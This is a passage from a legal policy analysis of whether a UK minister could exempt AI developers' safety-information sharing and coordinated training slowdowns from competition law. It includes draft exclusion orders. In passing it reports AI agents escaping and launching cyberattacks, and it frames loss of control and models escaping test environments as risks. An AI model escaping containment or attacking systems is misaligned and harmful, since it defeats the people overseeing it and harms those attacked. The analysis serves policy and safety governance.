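Sharing information about unreleased models is riskier. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), which UK courts inherited, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors could be enough for a concerted practice. Courts also presume that a company that stays in the market uses what it learns from a competitor. A developer could therefore be at risk just from listening to a rival's launch plans.

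An exchange that restricts competition might still be exempt under section 9. If the harm to users is small, a modest improvement in safety could make up for it. Indispensability is probably the hardest condition to meet. A developer can usually describe a flaw without giving the launch date of the model that has it, so section 9 would not protect disclosing the date.

The case for an order therefore rests mainly on legal uncertainty. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that developers may avoid even lawful cooperation because an investigation would cost them money and damage their reputations. Felstead suggests that this fear may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models, but a company also has an obvious commercial reason not to give an unreleased model to a close rival.

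The Frontier Model Forum also says that legal ambiguity can undermine information sharing. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

This was a request for guidance, which a regulator can provide without exempting anyone from the law. Anthropic had also asked for guidance in a 2024 submission to the US government, which Felstead quotes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reported a panel of competition experts' views on a harder question, whether developers should have special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anti-competitive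 standards in the name of safety.

Some people doubt that the law is much of an obstacle. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane, agreed with Altman that the company needed no waiver, and compared its work with rivals to airlines helping each other with safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a competition lawyer, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

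British companies also have clearer guidance than American ones. In December 2024 the US agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The CMA's 2023 guidance is still in force and covers information exchange in detail. It wasn't written for AI safety, but the CMA could publish a short supplement with examples much more easily than a minister could justify an exclusion order.

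The best reply is that guidance, like the CMA's promise in the pandemic, would leave customers free to sue. But that risk is small for most safety warnings, because a customer would struggle to show any loss from one developer telling another about a jailbreak.

The risk is greater when developers test each other's unreleased models, because they would learn more about each other's plans and would need enforceable promises of confidentiality. If a court found the agreement unlawful, it might remove the offending terms and keep those promises in force, but developers could not be sure of that in advance. Among the kinds of safety cooperation, this testing probably has the strongest case for an order.

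### An illustrative draft

The draft below is an illustration, not a government proposal. Like the health orders, it combines a stated purpose, a closed list of activities and a duty to notify. A real order would need fuller definitions and a statement that the Secretary of State is satisfied that the legal test is met.

**The Competition Act 1998 (AI Safety Information) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order**

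**Article 1: Duration.** This Order comes into force on a stated date and expires 12 months later.

**Article 2: Parties.** An "AI developer" is a business that trains general-purpose AI models and supplies them in the UK, or is actively trying to do so. An "evaluator" is an independent body that tests such models for safety.

**Article 3: Exclusion.** The Chapter I prohibition does not apply to an agreement between AI developers, with or without an evaluator, that meets the conditions in articles 4 to 6. The purpose of the agreement must be to prevent or reduce the risk of:

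- people losing control of an AI system;
- someone using an AI system for a serious cyberattack, or to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone stealing or tampering with an AI model.

**Article 4: Qualifying activities.** The parties may:

- warn each other about a dangerous capability, a flaw, a security breach or an incident;
- share methods and results of safety tests;
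- give each other, or an evaluator, access to a model for safety testing;
- share ways of fixing the problems they find;
- lend each other staff or computing power for these activities.

**Article 5: Limits.** AI developers may not share information with each other about costs, prices, customers, release dates or commercial plans. They may not agree to limit or delay the training or release of a model. They may use what they learn only for safety and security. An activity that breaks this article loses protection, but the rest of the agreement keeps it.

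**Article 6: Notice.** The parties must notify the AI Security Institute within 14 days of making or changing an agreement, and send a copy to the CMA. For an agreement already in operation, the 14 days run from the date this Order comes into force. The Institute must publish a register of agreements, but may leave out details that would help an attacker.

### Choices in the draft

Article 2 sets no minimum company size because a small company may be the first to find a serious flaw. The draft doesn't require the largest developers to share their warnings with smaller ones, because details of a flaw are dangerous if handled carelessly. The largest developers could therefore keep useful information to themselves. A minister could reduce that risk by requiring them to warn any developer whose models have the same flaw.

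Article 3 names particular risks because "safety" alone could cover almost anything, including rules on what chatbots may say about politics. The Banks and Schiff bill takes a similar approach.

The ban on sharing release dates will be the hardest part to follow. An engineer who hears that a rival's model can help make a weapon will naturally ask what the rival plans to do about it. The rival could explain how to fix the problem, but could not promise to hold the model back. Where possible, the companies should have an evaluator run the tests and pass on only the safety findings, much as the hospitals sent their costs to KPMG. If a rival must do the testing, its testers should not work on its product plans.

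Article 5 removes protection only from the activity that breaks it. If it removed protection more broadly, as the groceries orders do on a literal reading, one careless remark about a launch date could leave months of legitimate testing unprotected.

Companies would notify each agreement but not every warning they exchanged under it. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. Article 6 also covers changes to an agreement, which the health orders did not mention.

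The AI Security Institute is a natural recipient because it has tested frontier models for three years and could tell whether an exchange made technical sense. It is also part of the technology department, so a notice to it would reach a Secretary of State. But it works with developers as a partner, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for them. The institute may be reluctant to challenge companies whose cooperation it needs, and it has no particular expertise in spotting cartels, so the CMA would also receive a copy.

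The draft order is not retroactive. The Forum's members have been sharing information since March 2025, and they say this complies with the law. They could notify their agreement and have protection from the day the order came into force. No sudden emergency justifies backdating this order, as one did for the pandemic orders.

### How the draft does on the six tests

**Evidence of serious harm.** The draft probably meets this test. OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face, and Meserole testified that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI agents in their operations. It is less clear that the danger is exceptional. Meserole also said that the cyber capabilities of the latest models followed a long-running trend and should not have surprised anyone. That would count against the draft if "exceptional" meant unexpected, but the carbon dioxide order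 also dealt with a foreseeable problem. There is a reasonable argument that the possible scale of the harm makes AI exceptional.

The draft is most likely to fail on whether competition law is the obstacle. No developer appears to have publicly identified a warning or a test that competition law prevented. The Forum's members already share much of what article 4 would allow, and OpenAI says it needs no waiver. A UK minister would need to know more about possible safety collaborations. In September, a senior US official said enforcers also needed to hear more before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

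Outside evaluators may also reduce the need for rivals to test each other's models. The White House's AI task force expects leading developers to have partnerships with evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. One evaluator can test several companies' unreleased models without showing them to competitors. Felstead's best argument for cross-testing is that each developer has blind spots that another might notice, but developers could share much of their testing expertise with the evaluators.

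The draft easily passes the tests on a **closed list**, **prices** and an **end date**. Its list of banned information is longer than the one in the health orders, because release dates matter as much as prices in this industry. The 12-month limit would make a minister review whether the order was useful. If nobody had notified an agreement by then, the order should lapse.

This order only partly passes the test on **what the state can see**. The Institute would know who was cooperating and on what, but it would not see most of the exchanges. A minister could require the parties to keep records and show them to the Institute or the CMA on request. The companies might object that this would discourage frank warnings, but the records would help them if a customer or regulator later accused them of discussing a slowdown.

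Before signing this order, the minister should ask the CMA for guidance and ask the developers for examples of what they are holding back. The football order is probably a precedent, since it also removed legal risks that might never have materialised, but that is a poor reason to sign. An order would be much easier to defend if a developer could show that its lawyers had stopped an important test of an unreleased model, and that written reassurance from the CMA had not changed their minds.

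## Draft order two: an agreed slowdown

Developers would almost certainly need an exclusion order for a slowdown agreement, though they may not need one to share safety information. A minister would also find an order for a slowdown much harder to justify, because the leading companies would be agreeing to stop competing over what their customers most want.

In one such agreement, four of the largest frontier AI developers promise not to train or release any model above a stated threshold of computing power for six months. They keep selling their existing models and may still train smaller ones. Meanwhile, outside evaluators check the developers' newest models and training methods for signs that people could lose control of the models.

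In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks from technology, proposed a similar slowdown without a binding agreement. Its letter, signed by tens of thousands of people, called on every laboratory to pause training for six months. None did, which Felstead attributes to mistrust, since no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow.

The argument for an order has six premises, and a minister should sign only if all of them hold.

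### 1. The agreement would otherwise be unlawful

The CMA would probably treat this agreement as a restriction by object. The section 9 exemption would be unlikely to apply, because little competition over the most capable models would remain if the four leaders all stopped.

A different design might lower the legal risk. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Under American law, Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and much more if the companies sign a formal agreement. An intermediate version, in which each company has a separate contract with a shared auditor, is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still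 keep another's product off the market, and UK courts have held rivals liable for coordinating through a shared supplier.

Another problem, as Felstead points out, is that the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make companies keep to a slowdown are also evidence of an unlawful agreement.

The developers' best argument that they need no order comes from *Wouters*, a 2002 EU judgment that UK courts inherited. The Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar rule that restricted competition by banning partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of the profession. But unlike the Dutch bar, which had a legal duty to regulate lawyers, four AI companies have no regulatory role. An early article, *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021), suggests ways to reduce the tension between cooperation among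 AI developers and the EU ban on anticompetitive agreements. Careful design can reduce the legal risk of a joint test, but it cannot do much for an agreement whose whole purpose is to hold products back.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts, most of whom opposed an exemption for slowdowns, generally thought that the ordinary law was adequate. One suggested leaving safety to a standards body, and another wanted the American authorities to respond promptly to companies that asked about a plan in advance. They may still have thought a slowdown would be unlawful, because a court that struck one down would also be applying the ordinary law.

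The minister must also be satisfied that the ban is a real obstacle, and here the case is much stronger than it was for sharing information. The Anthropic Institute's June essay, which Felstead quotes, warned that a company pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society time to deliberate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can afford to brake alone. OpenAI has paused training by itself, but it did so to deal with its own escaped agents. Waiting half a year for checks on the whole industry would be a much bigger sacrifice. (An order would remove only the British part of the obstacle, since American law would still apply.)

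### 2. Preventing a catastrophe is a reason of public policy

Ministers have accepted food supplies, hospital beds and the finances of football clubs as reasons of public policy, so preventing mass deaths would count.

American courts have been less receptive to arguments about safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. One of the Chamber's experts cited the case to argue that competition authorities should not weigh safety against harm to competition, because they lack the expertise and because accepting one outside benefit could lead them to accept many others. Paragraph 7 largely avoids the problem of expertise because a minister does the weighing, but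 the football order suggests that the risk of accepting many other benefits is real.

Critics also doubt that safety is the companies' real motive. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Karpf observed that Anthropic had just made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Hanley and Rao, writing in the Washington Monthly in October, thought the request was a ruse but saw structured safety talks as a stopgap until Washington provided "real leadership".

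These are good reasons to distrust evidence that comes only from the developers, but they do not refute the premise. The legal test concerns the minister's reasons, and some people who do not sell AI models want the same thing. In September the lead lawmakers behind three American state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to agree a pacing framework immediately. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

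It is harder to show that six months would prevent anything. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models are different, and Amodei thought that spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Six months is half the shorter of those periods. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed the July statement because a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. The minister should see a plan for the six months before making an order, and should refuse to make one if the plan is vague.

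### 3. The danger is exceptional

Most earlier orders dealt with events that had already begun, but this one would rest largely on a forecast. The evidence is better for some dangers than for others.

People are already misusing AI models. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, collected headlines from a single week in September, including reports that Iran had used an Anthropic model to target US warships, that Anthropic had blocked a possible attempt to make biological weapons, and that another swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out a cyberattack before the one on Hugging Face. In June, Amodei cited the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI models were now tools of national strategic importance. Amodei also wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind.

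A catastrophic loss of control remains a prediction, which its supporters base partly on the speed of AI progress. Felstead reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would nearly triple during a six-month slowdown. But task length is an indirect measure of danger, and the Anthropic Institute conceded in its essay that the trend might level off.

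A minister may act on a forecast, as the December 2020 groceries order and the weapons order show. Those forecasts were easier to check than a forecast of an AI catastrophe, which nobody has seen. Shops had run short that spring, and the Ministry of Defence knew its own spending plans. To survive judicial review, the minister would need written evidence that this particular danger was plausible and close, preferably from the AI Security Institute rather than the companies that wanted the order.

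The danger may also be permanent, which would make it odd to call it exceptional. If models are dangerous because they keep improving, they will be at least as dangerous when the six months are over. The fuel order suggests an answer, because it applies only in a crisis, and the crisis is the exceptional event. An AI order could likewise apply only after a specific event, such as evidence that a model could do most of the work of building its successor.

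### 4. The reasons are compelling

A minister should not call the case for an exclusion order compelling if something less harmful to competition would work as well. An Act of Parliament would probably work better, and Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution. An Act could bind a fifth developer that refused to sign, and no company would need to discuss its plans with a rival. One of the Chamber's experts wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public.

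The best argument for an order is that an Act may come too late. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, and will seek it through its G20 presidency in 2027. The White House seems no more willing to impose a slowdown. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises its September terms for AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

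Parliament can legislate quickly in an emergency. It passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 six days after the government introduced the Bill. If the danger were urgent enough for an order, MPs would ask why they could not pass a short Act instead. The government could more easily defend an order as a stopgap if a Bill were already before Parliament.

Voluntary pledges would do less harm to competition, but they would achieve less. LaCasse reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signed the Dumfries House Principles in December, about two months after King Charles invited stakeholders to a meeting in Scotland. Companies will sign ten principles on responsible development much more readily than they will promise to stop training their best models.

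#### Who would lose from a slowdown

The harm to competition from a slowdown would depend on how far behind the other developers were. If the others were more than six months behind, the four could stop training new models without losing many customers and would save the cost of that training, which would entrench them. If the others were closer, they could catch up or overtake the four, and the most capable models might then belong to less careful companies. Both could happen at once, since a small British developer might be too far behind to benefit while a Chinese one caught up.

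Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones and keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A slowdown would also hold back some Chinese progress, because there would be no new American models to copy. But Chinese developers also do their own research and could use the six months to close the gap.

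Smaller developers and those that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would not have to join. In theory they would gain ground while the leaders held back, but the agreed threshold could become an informal rule for everyone. A cloud company might refuse to rent computing power to a developer that exceeded it, especially if the four were among its biggest customers. Open-weight models are also a weakness in the agreement, because nobody can recall a dangerous one after people have downloaded it.

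Supporters think these objections overlook the main problem, which is that competition itself drives the danger. Amanda Askell and colleagues, whom Felstead quotes, described the race to neglect safety as a "collective action problem", in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes it would gain by defecting. If so, the agreement is meant to suspend one part of the competition, and a minister should not count all of that lost competition as a harm.

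This argument is persuasive about the race to train more powerful models, but not about everything AI companies compete on. Amodei, who fears that race, also argues that competition can make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few had done so, the other companies usually became more interested in those practices. An order should therefore leave the four competing on price, service, security and the quality of their safety work.

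This is the weakest of the six premises. An Act of Parliament could achieve more with less harm to competition, and a slowdown by four companies could fail if a fifth was close behind. A minister could reasonably accept the premise only if Parliament could not legislate in time and the agreement included nearly every developer capable of reaching the threshold within six months.

### 5. The agreement can be described and checked

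Leicht (2026) says in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how to put it into practice. Leicht expects governments to try it anyway and warns that policymakers will choose a flawed version if nobody prepares. That is a good argument for drafting an order early, even if ministers never sign it.

An exclusion order must be based on something that companies can measure for themselves, because they must know in advance whether the order protects them. Defining the danger and banning anything that creates it would not give them that certainty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the draft treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is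 trying to build superintelligence.

Computing power is easier to measure. A developer can estimate how many calculations a training run will involve before it starts, and an auditor can check the total afterwards. A threshold based on computing power would easily be precise enough for paragraph 7, which requires only an agreement "of a particular description".

It is less certain that the agreement would be effective. Researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a model just below the threshold in the sixth month might be more capable than one just above it in the first. Developers could also improve an existing model by training it further or running it for longer on each problem. Counting all of a model's training towards the threshold would cover the further training but not the longer running time. A short agreement would at least leave less time for the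 threshold to go out of date.

The agreement should cover internal use as well as "release", with an exception for internal safety testing. If the main fear is that AI will start building better AI, a model could be dangerous while its developer is using it internally, and a ban on selling it would not help.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. The four developers' agreement would take the same approach on a smaller scale, leaving existing models on sale.

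Evaluators would need access to each company's computing records and staff to check compliance. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any slowdown, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has already begun working with some embedded evaluators. The evaluators could tell the other companies only whether each had complied, so that rivals learned nothing about each other's capacity.

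A company might still hide a training run in a data centre unknown to the evaluators, but it would have to trust its staff to keep quiet. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition for pacing by the end of July, according to Axios, and some of them would probably talk.

### 6. The slowdown can end

According to Felstead, the Anthropic Institute accepts in its essay that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It also concedes that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

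The developers should not decide when the slowdown ends, because a company that was behind might want more time while one with a finished model might want to restart. Outside evaluators would be less biased but have no democratic mandate. A minister has one but would need expert advice. An order that let the minister keep extending the exclusion by notice would face the objection that Parliament's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments raised in 2020.

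A fixed limit of six months solves most of this. If the evaluators needed longer, the minister would have to make and justify another order. But a fixed limit could cause a rush at the end, because all four companies would have spent six months planning their next models and could start training on the same day. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position, and prefers slowing it down to "flatten the curve".

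The companies could instead restart one at a time, as evaluators cleared each one. That would reward good safety work but also let the evaluators decide which company led the market. A single end date is cruder but fairer. To reduce the rush, the minister could require the evaluators to publish their findings at least a month before that date, to give the companies and the government time to respond.

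### Dairy, weapons and football as precedents

| Order | How it helps the case | How it differs | What a drafter could learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy, 2020 | It let competitors agree to produce less | Customers did not want the surplus milk | Ban attempts to drive out a competitor |
| Weapons, 2007 | Ministers acted before a crisis, for national security | The government was the customer and chose the members | Give the government a formal role |
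| Football, 2021 | It protected a deal for the benefit of people outside it | It renewed existing deals and withheld no new product | Put promised public benefits in the order |

The slowdown agreement combines three difficulties that the precedents dealt with separately. It would limit output that customers want, it would respond to a forecast, and most of the benefit would go to people outside the agreement. A minister could cite the three orders to show that none of these features rules out an exclusion on its own, but the orders offer much less support for an agreement with all three.

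The slowdown order should avoid a weakness in the football order, which did not make protection depend on the league's promised payments. In an AI slowdown, the corresponding promise is the outside checks. Without them the public would get only a delay, so the slowdown order should protect the companies only while the checks are taking place.

### An illustrative draft of the slowdown order

As with the first draft, a real order would need fuller definitions. It could rely on paragraphs 7(1) and 7(2), the same powers in the *Competition Act 1998* as the 2012 fuel order, because it neither applies to past agreements nor lifts the Chapter II prohibition.

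**The Competition Act 1998 (Frontier AI Slowdown) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order**

**Article 1: Duration.** This Order comes into force after both Houses of Parliament have approved a draft of it. It expires 12 months later.

**Article 2: Parties.** A "participating developer" is a business that supplies general-purpose AI models in the UK and can train one above the threshold in the Schedule. An "evaluator" is an independent body named in the Schedule.

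**Article 3: Exclusion.** The Chapter I prohibition does not apply to an agreement between participating developers that meets the conditions in articles 4 to 7. The agreement's purpose must be to give evaluators time to check whether people could lose control of the developers' models.

**Article 4: Permitted limits.** The developers may agree, for one period of up to six months, not to:

- train a model using more computing power than the threshold;
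- release a model above the threshold, or use one internally except for safety testing.

**Article 5: Trigger.** The agreement must provide that these limits take effect only when:

- the AI Security Institute has reported that a developer's model meets the danger test in the Schedule; and
- the Secretary of State has decided that the danger justifies a slowdown, and has published the reasons.

The agreement must also provide that the limits end after six months, or sooner if the Secretary of State decides that the danger no longer justifies them.

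**Article 6: What stays forbidden.** The developers may not:

- share information with each other about costs, prices, customers or future products;
- agree anything about the price or availability of existing models;
- refuse to let another participating developer join on the same terms;
- act together against a business that has not joined, or ask suppliers or investors to do so.

**Article 7: Checks and publication.** The developers must publish the agreement before it takes effect, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. They must give the evaluators access to their models, staff and computing records. The evaluators must report every month to the Institute and the CMA on whether each developer is complying. A developer that refuses access loses the protection of this Order.

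#### Choices in the slowdown draft

Article 5 copies the fuel order's two-stage method. The danger test in the Schedule might be met if a model can carry out most of the research needed to build its successor, or can escape from a secure test environment without help. This test would be the hardest technical part of the draft to write. A vague test would let a minister activate the agreement for a mild problem, as Kwasi Kwarteng arguably did with the fuel protocol in 2021.

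The draft sets no penalty for leaving early, but if one company broke its promise, the other three could sue it. The companies might prefer a right to withdraw after a month's public notice. That right would weaken the commitment, but the notice would warn everyone that the slowdown was failing.

Article 6 protects outsiders more strongly than the dairy order, which banned coordination only if its object was to remove a competitor. The right to join also matters because a developer that caught up during the six months could otherwise be left outside the agreement and under suspicion for continuing.

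An order under paragraph 7 cannot exempt anyone from the criminal cartel offence. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, however, individuals do not commit the offence if the agreement provides for publishing its key details in an official gazette before it takes effect. The developers' executives should insist on such a clause.

With these articles, the order would easily pass the four tests drawn from practice: a closed list, no sharing of prices, an end date and supervision by the state. The two tests in the Act itself would still be hard to pass, and careful drafting could not show that the danger was real or that an order was the right response to it.

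### Whether Parliament should have to debate it

The Act would let a minister make this order under the negative procedure, so it could take effect without a debate in either House. Karpf and Hendrix both asked who should set the pace of AI. Under this order, four companies would choose whether to slow down, with permission from one minister.

A supporter could reply that a few companies, under pressure from each other, already decide how fast AI advances without any public vote, and that an order would at least involve a minister who answers to Parliament. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer the laboratories to design these mechanisms voluntarily before the US government steps in, according to The Decoder. Several of the Chamber's experts were also wary of legislatures, and one feared that an exemption passed by Congress would reflect short-term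 politics and soon be out of date. A minister can revoke an exclusion order more quickly than Parliament can repeal an Act.

These are reasons to use a flexible instrument, but they don't justify avoiding a debate. The slowdown would harm people who had no part in it. Amodei's father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If Amodei is right, even a short delay could lead to avoidable deaths. Weighing those deaths against a lower risk of catastrophe is a political judgement that technical expertise cannot settle.

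Amodei also wrote that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate. It would be strange to gain that time through a decision the public's representatives had not discussed.

Speed, the usual reason for using the negative procedure, hardly applies to an order with a trigger, because the minister can make the order months before anyone needs it. It was a fair reason when supermarket shelves were empty. Parliament could debate the threshold, the danger test and the list of evaluators while the agreement was still inactive. MPs could not amend the order, but they could reject the draft and tell the minister what to change. If the evidence was too sensitive to publish, the minister could show it to a small group of MPs in confidence. When the trigger came, the minister could still act the same day.

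## What a UK order would leave in place, and the other UK routes

An exclusion order for a slowdown agreement would remove one legal obstacle in the UK. The developers would still be subject to American and EU competition law, their executives could still face prosecution in the UK, and no developer would have to sign the agreement. Other UK routes could address some of these limits, but the most powerful would need a statute or treaty that does not yet exist.

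### Agreements made abroad

Until the end of 2024, the Chapter I prohibition applied only to agreements that the parties implemented, or intended to implement, in the UK. Since 1 January 2025, section 2(1) of the *Competition Act 1998* has contained two tests. The prohibition covers an agreement that the parties implement, or intend to implement, in the UK if it may affect trade there. It covers any other agreement only if it is likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on UK trade.

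A slowdown agreement that included Google would probably fall under the first test, which is easier to meet. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and is part of the same undertaking as Google, so researchers there who stopped work on a model would be implementing Google's side of the agreement. Being American would not exempt the other companies, because the test depends on where the parties implement the agreement.

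Suppose instead that only American companies signed, that their only promise was not to train larger models in American data centres, and that nobody in the UK worked on those models. British customers would feel the effect months later, when the models would otherwise have gone on sale. The companies could argue that this effect was not immediate.

That argument would probably fail. The wording comes from EU cases that UK courts inherited. In *Gencor* (1999), an EU court accepted that a merger of South African platinum businesses would have an immediate effect in Europe, even though the companies would not dominate the market until the medium term. In *Intel* (2017), the EU's highest court held that a probable effect counts as foreseeable. A promise not to release a finished model would be an even clearer case, because British customers would lose it at once.

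Since the 2025 change, American developers would therefore need a UK order for some agreements that the Act did not previously cover. They also could not assume that being based abroad would prevent the CMA from investigating them, because the Court of Appeal held in 2024 that the CMA could demand documents from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen in its vehicle recycling case.

### American law

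A UK order has no force in the United States, where most of the developers are based. In a June 2026 piece on a coordinated pause, Felstead explained that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. If a court put a pause in that category, it would not consider the safety evidence that had persuaded the UK minister.

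A court might be more lenient if outsiders monitored the pause and it began only after a model failed a test. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the agreement. The trigger and the evaluators in the draft UK order would help the developers to argue this. But they would risk years of litigation to find out whether the argument worked. They would face claims for treble damages, like the one in the *Buist* lawsuit, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal authorities decided not to.

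The developers could not use the UK's permission as a defence in a US court. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v California* (1993), London reinsurers accused of conspiring to restrict insurance in the United States argued that British law allowed their conduct. The US Supreme Court found no conflict between the two countries' laws, because British law had not required what American law prohibited. Developers with an exclusion order would be in the same position, since they could obey both countries' laws by not signing the agreement.

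Companies have a better defence when a foreign government requires their conduct. In 2021, an American appeals court dismissed price-fixing claims against Chinese vitamin C exporters because Chinese law had required them to fix prices. But even a British law requiring a slowdown might not help American companies much, because American courts are less willing to excuse conduct inside the United States.

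A UK minister could write the order so that it protects the agreement only once the United States has passed an equivalent exemption. The UK would then avoid permitting an agreement that nobody could safely sign. This condition would delay the slowdown, but the leading American developers could hardly start one without protection under US law.

### EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the same kinds of agreement as section 2, including those that limit technical development. It applies to agreements that may affect trade between member states, wherever the parties are based. An agreement between developers that sell the same models across Europe would easily meet that condition. The European Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

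The treaty has an exemption much like section 9, so a slowdown agreement would face the same problem of leaving too little competition. EU law gives nobody a power equivalent to paragraph 7. The closest is Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, which lets the Commission declare in the public interest that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. But the Commission can do this only if the agreement either does not restrict competition or meets the conditions for exemption, so it cannot use Article 10 to make an unlawful agreement lawful.

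The Commission can also reassure companies informally. In April 2020, it sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, a trade association whose members wanted to coordinate supplies of medicines for hospitals. A similar letter might help developers that wanted to share safety information. A letter covering a slowdown would be much harder to write, and it would not stop customers from suing in national courts.

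### The criminal cartel offence

The cartel offence in the Enterprise Act 2002 still applies when an order lifts the Chapter I prohibition. Section 188 defines the offence by what individuals agree to do, such as limiting the supply of a product or service in the UK, and does not require a breach of the Competition Act. Executives who agreed to withhold new models from British customers might therefore commit it even if an exclusion order protected their companies. An agreement to cap training in American data centres is less likely to fall under the cartel offence by itself, because it would limit production outside the UK. Since 2014, prosecutors have not had to prove dishonesty. Besides the exception for agreements published in an official gazette, the Enterprise Act provides defences for people who did not intend to hide the agreement from customers or from the CMA, and for those who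 took reasonable steps to have lawyers advise on it first. A prosecution of executives who had published their agreement and had a minister's support is hard to imagine, but the Enterprise Act, not the exclusion order, would protect them.

### Permission without compulsion

An exclusion order cannot make a developer join a slowdown, and it gives the other developers only limited power over one that signs and later wants to leave. They could sue for breach of contract, but the agreement might still be illegal in the United States, and English courts can refuse to enforce a contract whose purpose is to break the law of a friendly country. In *Foster v Driscoll* (1929), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a deal to smuggle whisky into the United States during Prohibition. A safety agreement would be a much less blatant example than smuggling, but a developer that wanted to leave would cite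 the case.

A company might breach even a valid contract and pay the damages if it thought its next model would give it a decisive lead. An injunction would be a stronger remedy, but a British court would have difficulty enforcing one against a company training a model in Texas.

Companies that stay outside an agreement are a bigger problem. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models and are beyond the UK's jurisdiction. It singles out Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt, as a particular concern. An agreement among willing companies would do nothing about these models.

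The other UK routes differ mainly in whether they can make an unwilling developer comply:

| Route | Lifts the Chapter I prohibition | Binds an unwilling developer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion order (paragraph 7) | Yes | No | Available if the minister finds that the legal test is met |
| Legal requirement (paragraph 5) | Yes, for agreements needed to comply | Yes, through the law that imposes the requirement | No law requires a slowdown |
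| International obligation (paragraph 6) | Yes, if the minister makes an order | No | No suitable obligation exists |
| CMA guidance | No | No | Available, but not yet written for AI safety |
| Act with a power to halt models | Developers may not need an agreement | Yes, within the UK's reach | No Bill and no timetable |

### Agreements that the law requires

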